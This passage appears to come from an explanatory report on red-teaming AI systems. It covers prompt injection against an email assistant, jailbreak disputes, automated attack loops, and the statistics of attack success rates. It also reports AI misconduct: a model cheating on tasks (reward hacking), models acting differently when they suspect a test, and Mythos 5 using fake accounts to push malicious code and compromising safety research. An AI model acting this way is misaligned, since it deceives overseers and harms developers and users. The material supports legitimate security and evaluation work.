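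Developers also use people outside their staff. Anthropic finds crowd workers, some of whom do adversarial testing, through data-work platforms. It says it works only with platforms that share its belief in fair pay and commit to safe workplaces, and that its procurement contracts include its wellness standards for these workers. Such contracts are normally confidential, so outsiders can't tell what the standards require, or whether a worker who refuses a distressing task still gets paid for the day.

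Neither company gives figures on how much disturbing material its testers see or how many of them leave. Either could easily publish a limit on daily exposure. Programs can take over some of the reading, especially of hate speech and explicit material, where Microsoft finds machine judgement good enough. People would still have to read the subtler cases, such as the goodbye letters, and these may well be the most upsetting.

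### Rating, repair and retest

The team now has to rate two serious findings. Bullwinkel and colleagues explain that the first, a traditional security flaw, is much easier to rate because testers can usually explain such flaws and judge their severity. The second is harmful content. Here the team often doesn't know how likely the failure is, why it happened or which other requests would cause it, and people disagree about what counts as harm.

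The forwarding flaw deserves a high rating because any stranger can exploit it, the user doesn't have to make a mistake, and a stolen password reset gives access to other accounts. The attack succeeds only 12 per cent of the time, but the scammer can send the email fifty times. The goodbye letters fit a security scale badly because they involve no attacker or stolen data. But someone might die, so the team should rate that failure at least as high, and it needs a written policy that allows this.

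At Microsoft the product team would now take over. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise builders to assume that a model may produce any output after reading untrusted text and may reveal any private information it holds. The engineers would therefore make the main repair outside the model, by having the assistant ask the user before it sends anything to a new address. Microsoft's engineers followed similar reasoning with the server flaw in the video application. They updated the outdated component that caused it and moved that component to an isolated environment, where it couldn't reach the company's network.

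Better training also helps, but it isn't enough for this product. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra withstood 99.79 per cent of automated attacks with hidden instructions, up from 96.23 per cent for its predecessor. If the assistant did as well, a scammer who wrote to a thousand users could still expect about two successes. The second finding needs a different fix. When a message suggests that the user may be in danger, the assistant should hold the letters and point the user towards help, in words that a clinician has approved.

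A retest needs fresh attacks, and for these the team could copy how OpenAI measures resistance to jailbreaks. Half of the prompts in OpenAI's fixed tests come from an attacking program that it kept out of training, so Astra could not have learned that program's attack patterns. OpenAI also repeats jailbreaks from earlier test periods, in case an old weakness has returned. Microsoft repeated the whole cycle of attack and repair several times on its Phi-3 models. Repairs can create new risks. For example, if the assistant asks for approval forty times a day, its users will soon click "yes" without reading, so the testers should also check for that.

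### Deciding to release Claude Fable 5

After the retest, someone has to decide whether the product is safe enough to launch. Bullwinkel and colleagues don't think testing can ever make a system completely safe. They suggest aiming, as security professionals do, to make an attack cost more than the attacker would gain. The company might launch the email assistant with the approval step, or launch a version that can only read mail. The decision is harder for a frontier model, because some attackers have a lot of money and a lot to gain.

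On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released, in two forms, a model that could find and exploit software flaws better than any other it had tested. A small number of trusted partners got Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted. The public got Fable 5, whose safeguards include classifiers, which are separate AI systems that watch for dangerous requests. One part of the cybersecurity safeguard monitors Fable 5's internal activity and passes anything suspicious to a second model, which helps decide whether to block the request. When a request is blocked, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead on most interfaces. In the month before the launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on these safeguards by moving staff from other teams.

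Anthropic set a modest standard for the classifiers, expecting them to withstand several days of continuous attack by leading red-teamers but not to be perfect. To test this, red-teamers tried to get the protected model to complete a series of realistic hacking tasks. Anthropic chose tasks that its older models could usually complete, so that if the protected model failed, it would show that the safeguards worked and not that the model lacked the skill.

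In its launch announcement for Fable 5, Anthropic reported that a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for the flaws they find, had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of testing. According to the system card, the 1,000 hours is an estimate for the public part of the bounty, whose participants attacked Opus 4.8 with very similar safeguards, not Fable 5. They found two jailbreaks that each worked on a single, simpler task. Participants in a smaller private competition attacked Fable 5 itself, and none of their 2,000 submissions succeeded.

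The public participants made about 100,000 attempts, averaging about 36 seconds each. This suggests that most people tried something quick and moved on, while a serious attacker would spend days on one method. Anthropic says in the card that participants couldn't use the programming interface, which would have allowed heavy automation, or go back to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had a jailbreak for single questions within a few hours. About two days later it had a version that sometimes worked for several steps of a longer attack, and it was still testing when Anthropic released the model.

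The safeguards were probably the strongest that Anthropic had used, and they came close to the company's standard of several days. The bounty is weaker evidence for this than its headline number suggests. The specialists' attempts are stronger evidence, although the Institute warned against treating the time it took as a measure of the safeguards' robustness.

### The disputed jailbreak

Within days of the release, a well-known jailbreaker who goes by Pliny the Liberator claimed to have "liberated" Fable 5. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Pliny posted screenshots and said that a method using several AI agents had produced useful information on cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. Pliny also released what were supposedly the model's internal instructions.

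Anthropic answered that this was not a jailbreak of its safety systems. A spokesperson said that Pliny had coaxed the model into continuing after it had refused, a familiar weakness of nearly all language models, and that the classifiers worked independently of those refusals. The company examined the examples and found that Fable 5 hadn't produced some of them and that the rest contained general information that was already public. It also reviewed recent use of the model and found no evidence that anyone had obtained genuinely dangerous material from it.

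Much of this dispute is about what counts as a jailbreak. Talking a model out of a refusal is a jailbreak in the usual sense, because refusal training is a safeguard too. Anthropic counted only attacks that defeat the classifiers and give real help with something very dangerous. Whether such attacks succeed matters more for public safety than whether a model can be talked out of a refusal. But the company was judging a claim against its own product, and it had usage records that outsiders couldn't examine. SecurityWeek reports no independent check of the examples.

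Amazon researchers prompted Fable 5 into identifying several software flaws and, in one case, writing code that showed how to exploit one. The US government learned of this and imposed export controls, which led Anthropic to suspend both models from 12 June until 1 July. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that testers had found no universal jailbreak in thousands of hours of work in total. It also argued that recalling a model over one narrow jailbreak would, if applied as a general rule, stop nearly all new releases.

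*Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how Anthropic then followed the usual order of repair and retest. The company ran the same tasks on other models and found that several weaker ones could identify the same flaws, and that all eight it tried could write the same exploit code. It still trained a new classifier, which blocks the Amazon technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. By then Anthropic was also using the word "jailbreak" for minor cases, and it classed all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported so far as minor.

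### A scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic concluded that developers and governments needed a shared way to rate the severity of jailbreaks. Software vulnerabilities already have a shared rating system, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. Anthropic published a draft scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, which it had been working on with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google (Mitchell, *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, 3 July 2026).

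The scale runs from CJS-0, for findings that are only informational, to CJS-4, for critical ones, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Whoever rates a jailbreak scores it on four questions and adds up the scores:

- **Capability gain:** how far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have?
- **Breadth:** on how many different targets or kinds of attack does it work?
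- **Ease of weaponization:** how little skill and effort does it take to turn the technique into a working attack?
- **Discoverability:** how easily could an attacker learn the technique?

If the first score is zero, the rating is CJS-0. Otherwise the total sets a minimum level. Raters can raise that level, for instance if no repair is possible in the near future, but they can't lower it. This rule makes sense for a scale that companies will use on their own products, although a company that wanted a low rating could still give low scores on the four questions.

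Under the first question, a jailbreak's severity depends on what tools attackers already have. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used piece of software that became public in December 2021. Assuming, as Anthropic does, that no other tool could find the flaw that month, a jailbreak that led a model to discover it would have been serious. The same jailbreak today would be rated CJS-0, because every scanner detects the flaw. This is reasonable for one old vulnerability. But attackers' existing tools include other companies' models, so each time one developer releases a more capable model with weak safeguards, other developers' jailbreaks are rated less severe, even though the danger to the public may have grown. A government that used the scale would need to look at this baseline of existing tools as well as the ratings.

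The scale also wouldn't work for the email assistant. A scammer who gets it to forward a password reset gains no hacking ability from the model, so the finding might well score zero on the first question, ending the scoring, even though the victim would lose their accounts. Anthropic designed the scale to rate misuse of a model's abilities, but prompt injection needs a rating based on the harm to the user, like the one the red team gave it.

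### System cards as evidence

The developer reports its testing in a system card, which is the only record of it for most readers. Cards can exceed 300 pages, as Anthropic's does for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Developers also change cards after publication, so readers should note the version's date. Anthropic revised that card two days after publishing it, and OpenAI corrected some of Astra's health results in September 2026 after finding a configuration error in the tests.

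The invented assistant's developer might cover it in an appendix to the underlying model's card, as OpenAI did in late September for its always-on agents, called dots, which run on Astra. The appendix could truthfully report that the assistant resisted hidden instructions in 99 per cent of tests, but readers would also need to know who wrote the attacks and whether the approval step was on.

The Centre for AI Security and Safety at Simula, a Norwegian research organisation, examined how far outsiders can check such claims. It compared the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that outsiders can't reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results, because they depend on Anthropic's internal test software, unpublished methods, very large computing budgets,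 or settings that the public service doesn't offer. The centre found similar practices at OpenAI and Google, and thought Anthropic gave more detail than either on comparisons with competitors.

Their sharper criticism is that the card leads with a reassuring headline and gives little prominence to declines in safety. In a test by the UK institute, for example, Mythos 5 was about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research tasks. In long conversations about self-harm, without the additional instructions that Anthropic gives the model in its own app, Mythos 5 responded appropriately 54 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent for the earlier Mythos Preview.

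The self-harm example only partly supports them. The two figures have margins of error of 14 and 13 points, so their ranges overlap. Anthropic also mentions the decline in the card's executive summary, though only after stating that the models generally perform much like earlier ones. Fable 5 reached 96 per cent with the app's instructions, which was better than Opus 4.8. But people who use Fable 5 through another company's product may not have those instructions, and for them the lower figure is the relevant one.

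Simula also states that Mythos 5 is worse at blocking prompt injection, while Anthropic reports its best result yet on an outside benchmark for it. Both could be right. Anthropic's own summary puts Mythos 5 between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview on its coding and computer-use tests, so it did worse than one of them. The analysts also object to a safeguard that weakened the model's answers on some advanced tasks without users being told. That objection applies to the card's first version. By 11 June, Anthropic had changed the safeguard so that users would see a switch to Opus 4.8.

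Anthropic was more direct in a September 2026 card, stating in the summary that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. Clearer summaries make a card easier to read but no easier to verify. For the email assistant, the developer could give an outside tester the launch version, the invented mailboxes and the forwarding attack, and publish that tester's success rate beside its own.

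## Automated attacks and the measurement of success

The email assistant's developer and its outside tester could both report honestly and still publish very different attack success rates. One might type attacks by hand for a week while the other runs an automated attack program overnight. They might also count different things.

### The automated loop

Automated red-teaming usually runs three programs in a loop. An attacking model writes an input, the target (the model or application under test) responds, and a judge scores the response. The attacker uses the score to revise its input, then tries again. *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the common framework behind the automated methods. In some versions, a person steers the loop by choosing which attacks to pursue.

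For the email assistant, a tester would give the attacking model a goal, such as getting the assistant to forward the password reset, and let it send emails to an invented user. The assistant might ignore the first email, which the judge would give a low score. If a later email gets the assistant to open the password reset and draft a message without sending it, the judge scores that email higher because the attack came closer, and the attacker works from that version next. The loop ends when the assistant sends the message or the tester's budget runs out.

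The judge can be very simple here, because a program can check whether a message left the mailbox. If the goal were to write a scam letter, the judge would have to assess how convincing the letter was, and it would make more mistakes.

Attacking programs differ mainly in how they use the score. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tried three methods in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Their search method keeps a pool of attempts and asks a language model to vary them. Reinforcement learning also trains the attacking model to write better attacks on the particular target. Gradient methods calculate an input from the target's internal workings, and the researchers still find them unreliable against language models. GCG, a well-known gradient method, takes 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512) to work out a prompt ending of about 20 word fragments.

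Many researchers test the defences they propose by replaying a fixed collection of old attacks, or by running a standard attacking program that nobody has adapted to the defence, instead of running a loop like this. Nasr and colleagues took 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of them with reported attack success rates near zero, and attacked each with whichever method they thought most likely to work. They succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences.

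Two of those defences, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, try to keep a model focused on the user's request. Spotlighting marks untrusted text so that the model can recognise its source and not follow instructions in it, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after that text. Replayed attacks from a standard test set succeeded as little as 1 per cent of the time against these defences, while the search method succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time.

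Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence could hold at all, not how much computing it would take to break. Most products don't need to meet such a strict standard, since few scammers will spend a day of computing to steal one person's password reset. They also tested each defence alone, while developers normally combine several. Even so, the original near-zero attack success rates were almost no evidence of how the defences would perform against a determined attacker.

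### Who finds more, people or programs

Nasr and colleagues also held an online competition in which more than 500 people attacked defences. The participants succeeded in every scenario, while the replayed attacks succeeded in none. Participants produced 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting and 178 against Prompt Sandwiching. The researchers concluded in October 2025 that human red-teamers were still the best source of attacks tailored to a particular defence, although they are expensive and vary in skill. Attacking models have improved a great deal since then, so the gap between them and human red-teamers may have narrowed.

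Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users of Crucible, a free website where people try to break into systems built on language models. In a typical challenge, the user tries to extract a secret that the model is instructed to protect. Users who automated some of their work on a challenge solved it 69.5 per cent of the time, compared with 47.6 per cent for users who worked by hand. Working by hand was sometimes about five times as fast, mostly on challenges that needed a creative idea.

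The 22-point gap probably overstates what automation adds. Users chose their own methods, and someone who can write an attack script is probably more skilled and more determined than someone who can't. Only 347 of roughly 6,600 pairings of a user with a challenge involved any automation. The researchers inferred who was automating partly from how many requests a person sent, so the automated group would naturally include people who didn't give up early. In 187 of the 347 pairings, the user had also worked by hand. Users solved 63.1 per cent of these, compared with 76.9 per cent of the pairings that were only automated, perhaps because some people wrote a script only after getting stuck.

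Automation did best on challenges that required trying many variations systematically. So it makes sense for people to look for new attacks and for programs to vary and repeat the ones that work, much as OpenAI turns its human testers' findings into automated tests. A program can't find a failure that its judge isn't set up to detect. An automated attack aimed at stealing a password reset would never have flagged that the assistant corrected the spelling in a suicidal user's goodbye letters.

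### What counts as an attack

Attack success rate is the share of attacks that succeed, but testers use "attack" to mean different things. The rate per attempt is the share of inputs that succeed. The rate per forbidden request is the share of forbidden requests that the model fulfilled at least once, however many tries that took. The rate per attacker is the share of attackers who succeeded at least once. Testers can also combine the last two and measure how often an attacker who pursues a particular forbidden request eventually gets the model to fulfill it.

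The Crucible data allow all of these calculations, if each challenge counts as one forbidden request.

| Unit | What the rate measures | Result in Crucible |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt | Share of inputs that succeeded | 1.97% |
| Attacker and request | Share of user–challenge pairings that ended in success | 48.79% |
| Attacker | Share of users who solved at least one challenge | 58.9% |
| Forbidden request | Share of challenges that somebody solved | 100% |

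The company behind one of these systems could truthfully advertise that it blocked 98 per cent of attacks, even though attackers had broken every system on the site.

The right unit for measuring attack success depends on the threat. A scammer who sends one email to each of a thousand people cares about the success rate per attempt. Someone who wants instructions for a weapon can ask a thousand times and needs only one good answer, which they can then share, so the success rate per forbidden request matters more.

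Researchers sometimes compare success rates that were measured differently, without noticing. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, re-examined a study in which a new jailbreak method called Generation Exploitation scored 89 per cent on Llama 2, an older open model from Meta, while GCG scored 31 per cent. For Generation Exploitation, the original researchers collected 392 responses to each request, picked the most promising one and checked whether it was harmful. For GCG, they collected only one response to each request. If each try has a 1 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one of 392 tries works is about 98 per cent. The 58-point difference therefore doesn't show that Generation Exploitation is the better method.

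Chouldechova and colleagues then tested how often an attacker could succeed by repetition alone. They took 160 requests from another study and, without any jailbreak, sent each one 50 times to a Llama 2 model set to choose its words more randomly. The judge found at least one harmful answer to 83 per cent of the requests. The best of the 17 jailbreak methods in the original study had scored 88 per cent on that model, with a slightly different judge and about as many tries. Much of the success credited to the jailbreak may have come from repeated tries.

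### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose each attempt has the same chance p of succeeding, independently of the others. The chance that a single attempt fails is 1 − p, so the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n.

If p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is 1 per cent, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. With 300 attempts, the chance is about 95 per cent. The forwarding attack on the email assistant worked 12 per cent of the time, so 50 attempts would give the attacker about a 99.8 per cent chance of at least one success.

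The same reasoning gives an upper limit on the success rate when every attempt fails. The limit is the value of p that leaves a 5 per cent chance of n failures in a row, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. When n is large, this value is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 failed attempts, a tester can say with 95 per cent confidence only that the success rate is below about 1 per cent. For the 2,000 failed submissions in Anthropic's private competition against Fable 5, the limit would be 0.15 per cent per submission, if the submissions were independent.

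Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses this arithmetic to defend safety benchmarks against critics who consider them nearly worthless. The benchmarks work well for common failures. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 per cent takes 299 clean answers, and AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. A model that fails 0.5 per cent of the time is about 14 times as likely to give 520 clean answers as one that fails 1 per cent of the time.

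The evidence gets much weaker when the failure is rare. The same 520 clean answers are only about 1.3 times as likely from a model that fails once in 2,000 times as from one that fails once in 1,000. For failures rarer than about one in 70,000, even 100,000 clean answers would be less than twice as likely from the better model. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular danger is this rare, since nobody has good measurements for weapons-related failures. But if a danger is this rare, Kaur thinks developers should stop enlarging the benchmark and find other evidence.

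Better attackers can supply some of that evidence. In one of Kaur's invented examples, a red team breaks 90 per cent of unsafe models but only 10 per cent of acceptably safe ones. The team is therefore nine times as likely to fail against a safe model as against an unsafe one, and matching this with harmless-looking benchmark results would take thousands of prompts. If the team broke 85 per cent of the safe models too, it would be only 1.5 times as likely to fail against a safe model, although its success rate against unsafe models would be the same. A high attack success rate therefore isn't enough to make a red team's failures informative, because the team also has to fail more often against safer systems.

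A developer can check this by giving the same team a second target. CSET has suggested that safeguard tests might always include an unguarded version of the model for comparison. An older version with known weaknesses would be a stricter check on the testers, because almost anybody can break a model with no safeguards.

### Why real attempts are not independent

The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, but some forbidden requests are much harder to get answered than others. A model might always refuse nine out of ten forbidden requests and grant the tenth on 10 per cent of attempts. Its average rate would still be 1 per cent, but after a hundred tries at each request, an attacker would have answers to about one request in ten, not the 63 per cent given by the formula.

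Gray Swan, an AI security company, tested Claude Opus 4.5 against strong prompt injection attacks. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a single attack succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time. The success rate rose to 33.6 per cent within 10 attempts and 63 per cent within 100, so a persistent attacker would still get through more often than not. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been about 38 and 99 per cent. They were lower probably because the model resisted almost everything in some scenarios and gave way early in others.

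Chouldechova and colleagues saw the same effect when they increased the randomness of Llama 2's answers. The average success rate for a single attack attempt stayed at around 20 per cent over most settings, but the rate over 49 attempts rose. More of the requests now had a small chance of working, where previously they had almost none.

Attackers also learn from failed attempts, and the automated loop is designed to make later attempts better than earlier ones. This makes eventual success more likely than the formula predicts. Once people find an approach that works, they reuse it, so 200 successes may come from a single weakness. Developers react as well, for instance by blocking an account after several suspicious requests.

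These dependencies also weaken the 3/n limit. If 20 people with similar ideas make 2,000 failed attempts between them, those attempts are much weaker evidence than 2,000 independent failures, and they don't show that someone with a different idea would also fail.

### When the judge is wrong

If attackers make 10,000 attempts and 2 per cent succeed, there are 200 real successes. A judge that catches 90 per cent of real successes and wrongly flags 3 per cent of failures would count 180 of those successes, but also 294 of the 9,800 failures. The tester would report 474 successes, a rate of 4.7 per cent, which is more than double the true rate. About 62 per cent of the reported successes would be failures.

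The observed rate is the judge's catch rate times the true rate, plus its false alarm rate times the share of attempts that really failed. A tester who knows both of the judge's error rates can therefore recover the true rate. Here, subtracting 3 from 4.74 and dividing by 0.87 (the difference between 90 and 3 per cent) gives the true rate of 2 per cent. To learn the error rates, the tester needs people to grade a sample of the same responses, including plenty that the judge marked as failures.

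False alarms distort the measured rate most when the target is well defended. If better safeguards halve the true rate to 1 per cent, the observed rate falls only from 4.7 to 3.9 per cent, and even a perfect model would have an observed rate of 3 per cent.

Judges also make different mistakes with different models. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attackers break each of two systems half the time. A judge that is right about 80 per cent of the responses from each system can still report success rates of 46 per cent for one and 60 per cent for the other, because it misses more successes with the first and raises more false alarms with the second. Among real models, Claude 2.1 had an unusual way of answering safely that judges often mistook for harm. Another judge counted responses containing only technical markers and no words as successful attacks, until the researchers filtered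 them out.

An automated loop can make these errors worse. The attacking program has only the judge's score to guide it, so it may learn to fool the judge instead of the target. Nasr and colleagues guarded against this by checking all their attacks by hand.

Attack success rates can mislead when the test requests are not clearly forbidden. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten requests that a well-known study had classed as forbidden political activity, and for which it had reported success rates above 80 per cent on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They judged that answering only one of them would clearly break OpenAI's policy, that seven were borderline and that two were plainly allowed.

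### The UK and Gray Swan challenge

From 8 March to 6 April 2025, Gray Swan held what was then the largest public red-teaming competition. The UK AI Security Institute was its main sponsor, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also contributed. Almost 2,000 people attacked 22 models from eight or so companies, without knowing which model was which. Each model played an AI agent with simulated tools, and participants tried to make it do one of 44 forbidden things. In one case the agent was a medical clerk meant to protect patients' records. In another it was a sales agent, and participants had to get it to sell insulin at ten times the legal price. For some targets they wrote to the agent directly, and for others they hid instructions in material it would read.

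An automated judge assessed each attempt, and staff from the UK institute reviewed appeals by hand. This arrangement probably let through some false successes, because participants could win prize money by appealing rejected attacks but had no reason to report attacks the judge had wrongly accepted.

Participants made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 (about 3.5 per cent) succeeded. The rates for each model, which Gray Swan (2025) published in May, ranged from 1.47 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning to 6.49 per cent for Llama 3.3 70B. The full paper, *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), reports that participants elicited all 44 behaviours from every model. The attack success rate per forbidden request was therefore 100 per cent for all 22 models, although their rates per attempt differed.

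The paper also gives an average success rate of 12.7 per cent, with 5.7 per cent for direct attacks and 27.1 per cent for hidden instructions. That average is higher than the rate for any single model, so it can't be the share of all attempts that succeeded. It may give each behaviour equal weight. If participants made most of their attempts on the hardest behaviours, such an average would be higher than the overall rate. Crucible's users concentrated their attempts in a similar way, making about a quarter of them on the hardest of the 30 challenges.

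The best attackers did far better than these averages. Five people tied for first place with 924 separate successes each, which suggests that they had succeeded against every available target. Gray Swan had to rank them by speed.

Gray Swan and the UK institute then selected 4,700 of the strongest attacks and replayed them on 19 models, including two that hadn't been in the competition. With one attack per behaviour, models broke the rules on 20 to 60 per cent of the behaviours. With ten, most models broke the rules on nearly all of them. These rates are much higher than the competition's 1.47 to 6.49 per cent because the researchers kept only attacks that had already worked. More capable models weren't consistently harder to break. Attacks that worked on the most resistant models also tended to work on the weaker ones, so a tester with little money can start with those.

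### Results since 2025

A follow-up competition by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), described in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, covered only hidden instructions. Its partners included the UK institute and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Participants had to hijack an agent without its user noticing, which is close to what the scammer wants from the email assistant. The 464 participants made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models, and every model failed at least once.

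In December 2026, Gray Swan launched a public tracker of 17 benchmarks that it runs itself. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that prompt injection succeeded within 15 attacks in 2.3 per cent of cases against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and in 94.3 per cent against Nvidia's open model Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. In 2025, attackers needed only ten to a hundred attempts to succeed against nearly all models, so the best models have probably improved a lot, although the scenarios and attacks were different.

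The tracker also measures reward hacking, when an agent cheats on a task to get a good score, with no attacker involved. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent, so Google makes both the model that best resisted prompt injection and one that cheated in most runs. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan as saying the rate should be "very close to 0%", because agents get many chances to cheat in an ordinary working day.

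Gray Swan says it pays for these public evaluations and controls the findings. It also sells security services to AI developers and built 12 new benchmarks with Nvidia, so it has business reasons to stay on good terms with some of the companies it ranks. Nvidia's poor showing is some evidence that this hasn't softened the results.

### Why rates from different tests rarely compare

Claude Opus 5.5 cheated 4.1 per cent of the time on Gray Swan's tracker, where four OpenAI models did better. On CheatBench, which the nonprofit Center for AI Safety released in October 2026, it cheated 11 per cent of the time. It ranked as the most honest model there, and the runner-up cheated 39 per cent of the time, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. The two organisations set different tasks and may not have tested the same versions of OpenAI's models, so both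 results could be correct.

Success rates measured in different units can also make similar models look different. OpenAI counted single attacks and reported that 0.21 per cent of automated attacks with hidden instructions got past GPT-6 Astra. Gray Swan gave attackers 15 tries, and Gemini's rate on the tracker was 2.3 per cent, about ten times higher. With 15 independent tries, OpenAI's 0.21 per cent becomes about 3 per cent, so the two models might be about equally resistant, though these two numbers are not enough to tell.

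A stricter rule for counting successful attacks doesn't always produce a lower success rate. In another challenge, Gray Swan counted an attack only if it worked in all of several test cases. About 7 per cent of submissions passed, twice the rate in the 2025 competition with the UK institute. But participants in the stricter challenge could read the models' standing instructions, their reasoning and the judge's criteria, all of which helps an attacker.

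Chouldechova and colleagues say two attack success rates can be compared fairly only if they estimate the same underlying quantity and each measures it accurately. In practice, testers would have to use the same forbidden requests, the same kind of attacker with the same number of tries, and a judge whose errors they have measured separately for each model. The attacks should also be in the same language, because success rates can differ between languages.

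Comparing models within a single exercise is much safer because they face the same people and the same judge, but the results can still be skewed. OpenAI's o3 joined the 2025 competition near the end and received about 14,000 attempts, while most models received more than 60,000. By then, participants had spent weeks refining attacks on the other models, which may have inflated o3's attack success rate.

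Most of these problems are hard to correct afterwards unless testers keep detailed records. If a developer published the request, attacker, outcome and judge's score for each attempt, another tester could recalculate the rate using any unit. Developers have good reasons not to publish working attacks, but they could replace the text of each one with a code number.

### Models that suspect a test

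All of these calculations assume that a model behaves in a test as it would in use, which is getting harder to believe. UK AISI tested a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, and in 96 per cent of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). An alignment evaluation tests whether a model misbehaves on its own initiative, such as by sabotaging a task.

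If a model behaves better when it detects signs of a test, more testing won't reveal how it behaves the rest of the time. Kaur's statistical explanation is that once a model classifies its situation as a test and improves its behavior, that one classification determines all its later answers, so 10,000 clean results may carry hardly more information than one.

A model can consider that it may be in a test without acting on the idea, so the 96 per cent figure can't show how much the results would change. Anthropic has looked at this more directly with tools that read a model's internal activity. In 43 per cent of its automated audits of Mythos 5.2, up from 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, the readings linked the model's awareness of a test to a specific choice it made. In a post on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that the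 company published almost nothing about whether those choices made the model look safer or more dangerous, or by how much.

During a test by the UK institute, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. The institute and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they had tested, and both found that newer models behaved better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they disagree about whether better training or greater awareness of being tested explains the improvement. Counting more incidents in the same kind of test couldn't settle the disagreement.

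Jailbreak tests are probably less affected by a model's suspicion that it is being tested, because classifiers respond to the content of a request whether or not the model suspects anything. Where the model itself decides, suspicion could bias the result in either direction. A model might refuse more carefully because it thinks it is being graded. Or the email assistant might recognise the invented mailbox as fake and see no harm in forwarding a password reset that belongs to nobody, so the test would overstate the danger.

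Rules like Google's forbid testers from touching customers' data, so red teams can't use real mailboxes to keep an assistant from suspecting a test. They could instead run the same attack in several invented mailboxes, some crude and some with years of believable mail, and record how often the assistant mentions being tested in each. If the attack's success rate stays the same as these mentions become rarer, suspicion probably isn't affecting the result much.

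## External testers chosen by the developers

A developer can hire a virologist to test whether its model could help someone grow a virus, and the answer can be useful even if the virologist isn't independent of the company. Independence matters a great deal if the developer also wants the public to believe the answer. Ahmad and colleagues want OpenAI's external red-teamers to provide both expertise and independence. They say outsiders know things about medicine, law or regional politics that the staff don't, and that involving them reduces "real or perceived conflicts of interest". So far, developers' arrangements with outsiders have been much better at supplying expertise than independence.

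Some outsiders check a developer's claims without necessarily attacking its systems. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, uses the term "confirmation" for one kind of this work, in which assessors examine how the company ran its own tests and whether the results support its conclusions. Like red-teamers, these outsiders depend on the company to choose them and give them access, and the company usually has some say over what they publish.

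### How OpenAI recruits and uses experts

OpenAI starts a round of external testing by asking what harm might occur, to whom, and who might cause it. Its own staff usually choose the first areas to test, because they have seen early results and know where the model is likely to have improved. These areas determine whom the company recruits. For GPT-4, it prioritized natural sciences, cybersecurity and signs that the model might act autonomously or seek power. For the image generator DALL-E 3, it gave more weight to experience with misleading pictures and stereotypes. Ahmad and colleagues also consider testers' education, age, gender, location and languages. Testers can add new areas once they start work.

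Next, OpenAI decides which version of the model the testers get. A model without safeguards gives an early view of its underlying abilities, but it is awkward to use and may not show everything it can do. A version with some safeguards lets testers try its refusals. A version with all the planned safeguards is closer to the product, though it may lack the monitoring and enforcement that begin at launch. Only the released product has all the protections, and by then the public can use it too. Ahmad and colleagues say a developer "might choose" to name the version tested. Developers should do so routinely, because readers can't interpret a finding of no problems without knowing which version was tested.

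Testers get written instructions that describe the model and explain how to record findings. When OpenAI is looking for unforeseen risks, it leaves testers free to explore. For a more structured test, it specifies the threat model and the format of the results. Some testers reach the model through a programming interface, which lets them run scripts, and others use the product as a customer would. OpenAI also has a platform that shows several answers side by side. A typical record includes the prompt, the response, the type of harm, a severity rating and the reasons for the rating.

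OpenAI's staff then check whether an existing policy covers each example and whether the model broke it. If no policy applies, they decide whether to write one. An outside doctor can report that an answer is dangerous, but the company decides whether it counts as a failure.

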